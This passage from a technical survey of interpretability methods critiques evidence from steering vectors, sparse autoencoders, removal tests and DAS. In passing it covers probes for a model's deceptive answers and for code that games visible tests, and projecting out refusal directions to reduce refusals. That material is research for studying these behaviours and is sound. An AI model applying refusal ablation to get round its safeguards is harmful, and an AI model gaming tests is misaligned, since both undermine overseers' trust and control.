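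For larger edits, the effects of the parts can fail to add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose a model changes its answer only when some score rises by at least 0.8. With weights (1, 0), the whole edit raises the score by 1 and changes the answer, while each part raises it by 0.5 and does not. Adding the parts one at a time would then attribute none of the effect to either, while leaving them out one at a time would attribute all of it to each. Many experiments count changed answers, so their percentages need not add up to 100, and a part that a search has optimised for its effect may even have a larger effect than the whole.

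### Removing one direction from a steering vector

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) ran the leave-one-out version of this test. They first compared steering vectors built from different hidden states in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors were meant to make the models mention something such as cats or coffee, adopt a style such as heavy emoji use, refuse, or answer with nonsense. A judge model counted an output as a success if it showed the intended behaviour and was readable.

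Vectors made by the common method of averaging hidden states over answers that show the behaviour had an average success rate of only 20%. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had answered, succeeded 48% of the time. Averaging over the prompt and the answer together gave 43%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the useful signal comes from states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour. An average over an answer would still contain some of that signal, because a model writing in a certain style has to keep preparing to continue in it.

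To test this, they collected states from just before the behaviour began, subtracted matching states without the behaviour, and took the first principal component of the differences, which they called the execution direction. They then projected this direction out of the vectors made from answers and steered again with the resulting vectors.

| Vector averaged over | Model | Success before | Success after | Share of success lost |
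|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Gemma | 28.1% | 20.8% | 26% |
| Answers only | Llama | 11.9% | 8.7% | 27% |
| Answers only | Qwen | 19.3% | 12.3% | 36% |
| Prompts and answers | Gemma | 52.1% | 30.5% | 41% |
| Prompts and answers | Llama | 23.1% | 14.9% | 35% |
| Prompts and answers | Qwen | 52.7% | 33.4% | 37% |

Removing the execution direction, one of several thousand, eliminated between a quarter and two fifths of the success. Ye and colleagues emphasise this loss, which fits their explanation, but at least by this measure, most of each vector's effect lay outside that direction.

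The test would be more convincing if it also removed a control direction that overlaps with the steering vector as much as the execution direction does. Without that control, it is hard to say whether the execution direction is special or whether removing any component of that size would have reduced the effect as much. A random direction would be little use as a control, because in a space this large it would be almost at right angles to the steering vector and removing it would change very little. The execution direction also came from the method that steered best in the main comparison, so removing it could be expected to weaken any vector that overlaps with it.

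A second experiment from the same paper gives clearer evidence about which part isn't needed. States from just before a behaviour also contain a lot of information about the question and the chat format. So for each prompt, Ye and colleagues wrote a matching one with the same final question and the same half-finished answer, but without the instructions and examples that called for the behaviour. The two states were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Subtracting the second from the first left a vector whose direction was quite different from that of the original state, with cosines of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.52 respectively.

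That leftover vector worked much better as an edit. Averages of the full states succeeded 29% of the time in Gemma, 41% in Qwen and 17% in Llama, while averages of the leftovers succeeded 86%, 73% and 55% of the time. Subtracting ordinary negative examples gave 60%, 58% and 35%. Much of the length of the full states was evidently along directions that didn't help. Even if such directions have no effect on the target behaviour, they can disturb the text and so limit how strongly one can steer.

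### Splitting a truth direction into features

Both experiments split a vector in two, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a finer split. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features to investigate which of them carry the effect of a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model read factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and replied "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. The probe was a published truth direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

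They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used |w·d|, the size of the dot product between the probe direction w and the feature direction d. The second used the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's strength. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far more than chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature in the top 100, but most of the features in each list were not in the other.

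Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting each one's strength times its direction from the hidden state. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes didn't come from a general breakdown. The order was the same when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, though the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

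The next table compares sets of 16 features with removal of the whole probe direction. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's output, which is 100% by construction when the whole direction is removed.

| What was removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 40% |
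| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the model's behaviour. But the features most aligned with it don't explain that effect. In a direct comparison, removing those features had little more than a third of the effect of removing the whole direction, even though it took away more than twice as much of the hidden state's length as removing the shared features did.

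Removing the 16 shared features had two thirds of the effect of deleting the whole direction. But it changed the probe's output by only 5% (last column), so it left the state's component along the probe direction almost intact. It is hard to see how so small a change could have so large an effect. More likely, the shared features act mainly through the parts of their vectors that lie outside the probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the SAE has concentrated the direction's effect in those features. They could be right, because 5% is an average and the change may have been larger on the statements whose answers flipped.

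The two single rankings ignored how strongly each feature was active, which helps explain their poor results. To first order, removing a feature changes the output by the feature's strength times its gradient. Without strength, either ranking could put a seldom-active feature near the top. Tiwari and colleagues accounted for strength when choosing the features in the second row of the table. They trained a sparse set of weights to reproduce the probe's output from the features' actual contributions to it. This used no information about the model's answers, yet the selected features had almost the same effect as the whole direction. Only three of them were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. So the probe could identify features that mattered, as long as the researchers also considered how active the features were.

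As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features in order of importance, the proportion of answers that changed rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The average preference for "True" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then rose back to 1.87. Removing the last 30 features evidently had the opposite effect to removing the first 96, and cancelled most of it.

The paper also emphasises that 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. However, the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the edit. If "True" and "False" answers had been equally likely to change, we would expect about 80 changes to "False" and 10 to "True". The features seem to favour "True", but the evidence for this is weaker than the raw counts suggest. The edit didn't make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

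These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, and the choice of probe matters. Tiwari and colleagues left out a logistic probe because its top features depended on how strongly they regularised it. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but its top 30 features under the weakest and strongest regularisation had an overlap of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why running a steering vector through an autoencoder misleads

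*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons why the list of active features can be badly wrong when a steering vector is fed directly into an existing SAE. Its main example is a mean difference for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

An SAE adds a constant bias b to a feature's reading e·h, where e is the feature's encoder vector, and then sets low values to zero. Researchers train SAEs on hidden states, which have much larger norms than a typical steering vector, so the biases dominate when the input is a steering vector. The most active feature for the corrigibility vector had a strength of 95.0, but the same feature had a strength of 89.1 for a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same for both inputs,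 so the corrigibility vector's top features mostly reflected the SAE's biases.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary hidden states have a strongly negative value along some feature directions whatever the text is about, and the SAE's biases compensate for it. Suppose that e·h averages −80 with the concept and −86 without it, and that the bias is 86. The feature's strengths are then 6 and 0, a difference of 6. But subtracting the means removes the large negative value, so the SAE gives the difference vector a strength of 6 + 86 = 92. Doubling the vector only raises this to 98.

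The second problem is that feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, but a steering vector can reduce a feature. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The SAE gives zero for a feature that the vector reduces, and it may also activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector reduces it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its cosine with feature 14004 is −0.82. The SAE therefore listed feature 3517 as something the vector adds and left out feature 14004.

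These problems may explain some earlier failures that Mayne and colleagues describe. In one study, vectors reconstructed by an SAE were much worse at making a model translate from English to Spanish. In another, removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

They propose reversing the order of the two steps, running the SAE on the positive and negative states separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The SAE's inputs are then ordinary hidden states, and the differences can be negative, but each difference now includes the errors of two reconstructions.

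### Training an autoencoder on differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead trained a new SAE on the differences themselves. They paired each hidden state from the positive texts with the most similar state from the negative texts and subtracted one from the other. The SAE has only 16 features, of which four are active on average. Its decoder has no bias, so every reconstructed difference is just a sum of feature directions.

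They applied this to medical texts compared with general ones, and to unsafe responses compared with safe ones, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at two depths each. To test whether a direction represented a single concept, they steered with it on 128 instructions, asked a language model to name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and measured how similar the names were. The average similarity was higher for the SAE's directions than for the mean difference in seven of the eight comparisons. For the medical texts, it was 0.33 to 0.46 for the SAE's directions, which had recognisable subjects such as cell signalling, treatment and research findings, and 0.14 to 0.21 for the mean difference. Part of this improvement came from filtering out unclear or redundant directions, as Hiramatsu and colleagues confirmed by filtering randomly chosen differences in the same way.

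Hiramatsu and colleagues also steered with the mean difference between the unsafe and safe responses, which in most settings had little of the intended effect. Using the SAE, they found that this vector contained directions that worked against the effect, much like the concept part in the last row of the table for the two-unit example. When they projected out one of these directions, the intended effect grew at the earlier layer in both models but stayed small at the later one. They then rescaled the vector to its original length, so some of the gain may have come from steering more strongly along the remaining directions. Still, someone who tested only the whole vector might have concluded that it contained nothing useful.

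In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) avoids the encoder problem differently, by training a probe on feature strengths and multiplying the probe's weights by the feature directions to get a steering vector. Two such vectors, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks, were almost at right angles. Both made the model ask the user for help less often, but only the first made it use other tools more. Edits for separate concepts can therefore share part of their effect without sharing a direction.

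### How much of the effect lies in the reconstruction error?

In the experiment on truth features, the cosine between the original and reconstructed states averaged 0.89, and the squared reconstruction error was about a fifth of the total. A list of features omits any effect that an edit has through this error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Using a linear map from the hidden state, they could predict roughly half of the error's variance (15% to 72%, depending on the SAE), which would be impossible if the error were random noise. The SAEs seem to miss whole subspaces, and larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones.

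They then tested how much the error affects the model's predictions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, which made next-word predictions worse. They then added back either the linearly predictable part of the error or the rest. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the predictable part. However, this experiment measured predictions on ordinary text, and an edit could depend on the error much more or much less than its size suggests.

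Tiwari and colleagues repeated their analysis in Qwen3-8B with a probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. Only 26% of the probe's output came from the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% came from the error. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed states and almost none on real ones. An analysis of features could therefore have missed most of the direction. The experiment tested how well the concept can be read from the model's states, so it doesn't show what drives the model's behaviour. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that the error can carry enough information to restore a behaviour after an edit to selected features has suppressed it.

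*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives the most direct measurement. Li removed one feature at a time at one layer of a small model and measured the change in the hidden state at the next layer. A second SAE split that change into a change in features and a change in error. Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero.

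With this type of SAE, a tiny edit can change which features are active. Suppose an SAE keeps only its top feature, and two features at right angles score 1.00 and 0.99. An edit that lowers the first score by 0.02 moves the state by about 0.02. But the SAE now describes the state with the second feature instead of the first, so its reconstruction moves by about 1.4. Since the reconstruction and the error must add up to the state, the error moves almost as far in the opposite direction.

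Li found that removing one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of public SAEs. The features that switched on or off accounted for a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the hidden state, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. For a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, that ratio was 0.045.

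Li also tested the effect of ignoring the change in the error, using a task in which Pythia-70M chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. Li predicted how removing a feature would change the feature strengths at the next layer, wrote the predicted strengths into the model, and kept the error at its value from before the edit. One version of the prediction let the set of active features change, and the other held it fixed.

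| Prediction | Median relative error in feature strengths | Average error in the model's verb preference |
|---|---|---|
| Active features can change | 0.121 | 0.285 |
| Active features stay fixed | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 1 | 0.237 |

The version that described the features much better predicted the model's behaviour less accurately, and was even less accurate than assuming the edit had no effect. The problem compounds over several layers. When Li followed an edit through two layers and kept only the change in features at the intermediate layer, the relative error at the end was 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.05 when Li used the full hidden state throughout.

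By the addition rule, an edit's effect is the sum of a feature term and an error term, and with a TopK SAE these can be large and opposite. In that case, their individual sizes reflect how the SAE selects features more than they reflect the model, so this evidence doesn't show that most of the effect "is in the error". The safer conclusion is that researchers shouldn't hold the error fixed when they follow an edit through later layers. Li's output test covers one task in a very small model, so the size of the problem in larger models is still unclear.

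### How the choice of dictionary changes the answer

The set of feature directions in an SAE is often called its dictionary, and different dictionaries can split the same vector very differently. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and one on chat conversations. It uses each to split the refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, and on chat text they explained broadly similar shares of the variance, 75% and 81%.

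For the refusal direction, the difference was far larger. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The top chat features were active at the ends of harmful or harmless requests, while the top web-text features had no obvious link to refusal. The experimenters also projected out the feature from each SAE that was most aligned with the refusal direction. Removing the chat feature reduced refusals more than removing the web-text feature did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Whether the effect appears to be carried by a single feature or spread over dozens therefore depends on which SAE is used to split the direction.

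The training text also mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model's states for chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's states for web text. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar improvement in Gemma after existing SAEs were trained further on chat text. The cosine between the original and rebuilt refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98, so the share of the direction's squared length that the SAEs missed fell from about 26% to 4%. An experiment using the SAEs without this extra training would therefore have left far more of the direction, and possibly of its effect, in the error.

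A larger SAE dictionary helps, but even a very large one may leave some of an edit's effect outside its features. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the rest stayed about the same size when the number of active features was fixed. Conclusions about features may also not carry over to a larger dictionary. Duan could predict from a feature's statistics how cleanly it would steer Llama-3.1-8B, but choosing features this way became less reliable with an SAE four times as large.

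The features an SAE learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same data, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the starting point than an older design. In Li's TopK SAEs, only a fifth of the feature directions from one run matched a single direction from another, and the rest required combinations of several. Tiwari and colleagues attribute two thirds of an effect to 16 features, but that number depends on the SAE they used as well as on the model. Repeating the removal with SAEs from other training runs would show how much the result depends on the SAE.

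## Does a successful edit show that the model uses that direction?

A successful edit along a direction shows that moving the hidden state along it can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. Researchers usually test whether such movement has an effect by adding the direction to the hidden state. They test whether the model depends on the direction with the removal test, which deletes the hidden state's component along it.

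Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network in which the two properties are separate. It has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state (h1, h2, h3) is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h2 + h3, so the network returns x.

| Unit | Contains x? | Change in output if we add 1 | Change in output if we set the unit to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
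| h1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | No | 2 | 0 |
| h3 | Yes | 1 | −x |

A probe could read x from h1, but the output does not depend on h1. The strongest edit is along h2, which is zero in every ordinary run. Only h3 carries x to the output, and a researcher who chose directions by the strength of the edit would miss it.

### A direction that steers without carrying the natural effect

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a language model. Qwen3-4B makes fifteen moves through a maze described in text. Partway through, an unavoidable wind carries it to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. The runs come in matched pairs, and in one run of each pair the text announces the destination three steps ahead. The concept is valence, or how good or bad the outcome is, and the direction is the mean difference between states after good and bad outcomes.

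The model is clearly susceptible to the valence direction in particular. To test this, they measured how far a bad announcement moves the model's state along that direction, then added the same displacement to runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while each of eight control directions of the same length changed at most 1%. At six times that strength, the valence direction changed about 50% of actions, while random directions changed 3% to 4%.

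But a bad announcement changed about 41% of actions, and a good one about 24%. A push of natural size along the valence direction therefore reproduces less than a tenth of a bad announcement's effect.

The removal test supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues measured how differently the model acted after good and bad announcements. The score was 0.313 in unedited runs, 0.303 with the valence direction removed and 0.314 with a random direction removed. The confidence intervals run from about 0.24 to 0.38, so the test could have missed a modest dependence on the valence direction. Removing that direction did change 8.2% of individual actions, against 0.5% for a random direction, so the small change in score can't be explained by the edit having no effect on the model's behavior.

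How much a model depends on the direction seems to vary with the model and its training. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the part of the component that depends on the announcement lowered the score from about 0.51 to 0.45. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning. After training, removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the gap between the action probabilities after good and bad announcements by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The gap itself was about half as large after training, which inflates the percentage, but the absolute reduction also rose, from 0.004 to 0.022. The Qwen3-4B result comes from a single training run.

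"Valence" may also be the wrong name for the direction, because the value along it apparently depends more on what the model had read beforehand than on where it landed. In replayed transcripts from Qwen3-4B, swapping the earlier announcement for its opposite slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes along the direction, measured one turn after the wind. Swapping the sentence that reported where the model had landed removed only 18% of the difference.

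### Why removing a direction can change nothing

A removal test can find no effect even when the model uses the direction removed, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Suppose two units each hold the value c, which is +1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" when their sum is positive. Removing either unit alone leaves every answer unchanged, but removing both makes the answer independent of c.

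In a transformer, the second copy can be at another token or in another layer. Li and colleagues edited only the token at which the model chooses its move, at one or three layers, and they acknowledge that later layers could recover the announcement from earlier tokens. Some of the information may also have survived in the edited state. They fitted the direction to states after the wind, and its cosine with the corresponding direction before the wind was 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees, so projecting out one direction leaves a good part of the other.

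Makelov and colleagues also mention that some components may stay inactive until an edit disables the ones that normally perform the task. In a removal test, the model would then compensate for the removed direction, even though it used that direction before the edit.

So the valence result is good evidence that the announcement's effect doesn't depend on this direction at the sites tested, but it isn't evidence that the model never uses the direction.

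### Part of speech in BERT

Elazar and colleagues named this kind of removal experiment amnesic probing in 2021. The researcher erases a concept from the hidden states at one layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and measures how much worse the model gets at its own task. As a control, the researcher also erases an equal number of random directions, because almost any damage to a network makes it somewhat worse.

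Elazar and colleagues erased concepts with INLP, which projects out one probe direction after another. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on part of speech in BERT with their own, smaller erasure. They erased part of speech from one of BERT's twelve layers at a time, and BERT's task was to predict words.

With LEACE, accuracy and loss changed only mildly up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect came at layer 6. But INLP deleted 360 of the state's 768 dimensions and the random control deleted only 18, so we can't tell how much of that effect came from removing part-of-speech information. Linear probes predicted part of speech best at earlier layers than the one where LEACE did the most harm, so we would have picked the wrong layers if we had used probe accuracy to decide where BERT relies on part of speech.

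Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. I think the effect could instead peak there because BERT has few layers left in which to recover the part of speech. Erasure at layer 3 leaves nine layers in which BERT could infer it again, for example from the identity of the word, which LEACE leaves largely intact, while erasure at layer 11 leaves only one. The late peak may therefore not show where BERT first uses the concept.

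They therefore also erased part of speech at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each erasure to the states that the previous erasures produced, because otherwise the concept could reappear. The table gives the loss on ordinary text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Frequencies alone |
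|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The random erasures did almost nothing, so these models seem to depend on linearly encoded part of speech. The size of LEACE's effect is harder to trust. Pythia 12B ended up worse than a table of token frequencies, which is hard to explain by the loss of part of speech alone. An older, cruder erasure method caused even larger losses, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to collateral damage. Some of LEACE's effect may have the same cause. Removal tests can therefore miss a dependence because of redundancy or exaggerate it because of collateral damage.

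### How two useless directions make a working edit

Makelov and colleagues show that interchange can mislead when it swaps only part of a state, even though it seems safer than adding or deleting a vector because it uses only values that the network computes itself.

In the three-unit network, the base input 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and the source input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). A successful swap should make the network output 5.

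| Direction swapped | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 combined, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping h1 has no effect because the output does not depend on it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. They call h2 dormant because it is zero for both inputs, so swapping it also changes nothing. Yet a swap along the diagonal between h1 and h2 changes the output exactly as intended.

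An interchange moves the base state along a direction by the difference between the two states along that direction. Along the diagonal, this difference is 4 × 0.71 ≈ 2.83, and all of it comes from h1. Moving the state by 2.83 along the diagonal adds 2 to h1 and 2 to h2. The change in h1 has no effect because that unit is disconnected, but the change in h2, the dormant unit, raises the output by 4.

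Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to supply a missing name. For example, if the text says that Mary and John visited a shop and John then handed some milk to someone, the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on which name came first, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP at layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to look for a name-order direction in that MLP's 3,072 hidden activations. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected.

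In the next table, "preference removed" is how much the model's preference for the right name fell, as a percentage of the original preference. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
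| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. Swapping all the activations slightly strengthened the right answer, so the actual difference between the two sentences' activations in this MLP doesn't have the same effect as the learned edit. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names.

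The residual-stream direction did much better when tested, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues consider it largely faithful to the model's computation, so they aren't arguing against DAS in general.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that h3, which everyone agrees is the right direction, would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part.

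In the three-unit network, every direction at right angles to (0, 2, 1) is disconnected. The direction h3 therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With only the connected part, the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 loses 80% of its effect.

This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as an interchange along a direction requires, the output is 5 again and h3 passes. The diagonal direction then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction and both vectors share it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. The test fails to single out the illusory direction with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here, though not quite for the reason they give.

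Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are somewhat arbitrary in such a small network, since rotating the hidden units would give the diagonal the role of h3. They argue that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

The reply's more general point seems correct. Inputs can make hidden states vary along directions that later layers ignore. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part, so finding such a part isn't enough to discredit the direction.

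Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to such a task, so one that removes about half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this may produce a direction that only yields that one answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the names task, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

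Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent structure in the network, which reasonably describes what the network can be made to do. But the most informative result on whether the model uses the direction is the −8% from swapping all the activations, which doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction.

### When a learned part has more effect than the whole

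*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general method. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on through a site. A direction found by DAS often has a larger effect, and the paper examines where the excess comes from.

Small effects add up across orthogonal parts, so one part of a change can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the source input changes the state by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state then raises the output by 1. We can split the change into a part along (0.92, 0.38) and a part at right angles to it.

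| Part swapped | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | +1.21 |
| At right angles to it | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | +1 |

Patching the selected part does better than patching the whole state because it moves the second coordinate, which the change of input leaves alone, not because it isolates the concept any better. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, whole-state patching would have no effect, but a swap along the diagonal would still raise the output by 0.5. The diagonal would again combine a disconnected direction (the first coordinate) with a dormant one (the second).

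When all inputs share one direction to which the output responds, the largest effect a single direction can have is

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the state. The best direction lies halfway between the two. At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.21, as in the example. Just before the output, the median angle in tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

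DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so training rewards edits with a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, where whole-state patching is equivalent to replacing the entire input, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median DAS effect in each model was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect.

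They then changed only the training objective, to penalise the squared distance from the whole-state effect. From the same starting directions, DAS now found directions whose effects were a median of 3.0% away from the whole-state effect. The excess came from the objective, not from anything special about the concept.

Results inside the network were similar. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the verb "cherished". At layer 10, swapping the verb's whole state produced 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while swapping one DAS direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention patterns at their unedited values, the DAS effect fell to 9%. The DAS swap had worked mainly by increasing later tokens' attention to the verb.

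At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect where whole-state patching had none. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

Training towards the whole-state effect at each site again removed most of the excess. Training for an effect of a certain size tends to produce one, so this doesn't show that the new directions are the right ones. The mean difference, which involves no training on the output, also came close to the whole-state effect on most tasks.

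They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If only the learned direction has an effect, don't treat it as evidence that the network uses the site.

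They also suggest repeating the edit with attention frozen. Patching a second part of the sentence partly guards against redundancy, but it would miss information spread over three or more places.

Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the check concerns the size of an effect and can't identify the right direction. The diagonal in the three-unit network would pass because its effect exactly equals the whole-state effect. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an effect of 140.7%, which exceeds the whole-state effect of 123.6%.

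### The best possible edit at a random location

Researchers also use successful edits to argue that a behaviour is located in a particular part of a model. *Inference-time intervention*, a method for making models more truthful, uses probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a mean difference to the output of each. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated this with Alpaca-7B on TruthfulQA. Editing the probe-chosen heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. Taken alone, this result looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

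But both the choice of heads and the edits came from the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the mean difference is probably noisy too, so the random heads may just have received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained an update to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. The update adds a vector through the chosen heads, with a strength that depends on the current state.

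Editing the probe-chosen heads this way worked about as well as training the output weights of every attention layer, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five matched the full training, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The probe-chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of what it writes.

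An edit's strength could depend on every head in the layer even when it wrote through only one, so the edits were not completely local and the single-head result is a little less surprising. But if several unrelated locations all allow a near-optimal edit, success at one of them can't show that the behaviour is located there. The experiment included no removal test, so the probe-chosen heads could still have a special role in unedited runs.

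*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises the same concern about causal tracing and factual edits, noting that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best available.

### When steering, erasure and DAS agree

A conclusion should be more convincing when several kinds of edit support it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used steering, erasure and DAS to study how language models represent whether an answer is correct. They conclude that the correctness direction is causal and necessary, and that the effect fits in at most five dimensions.

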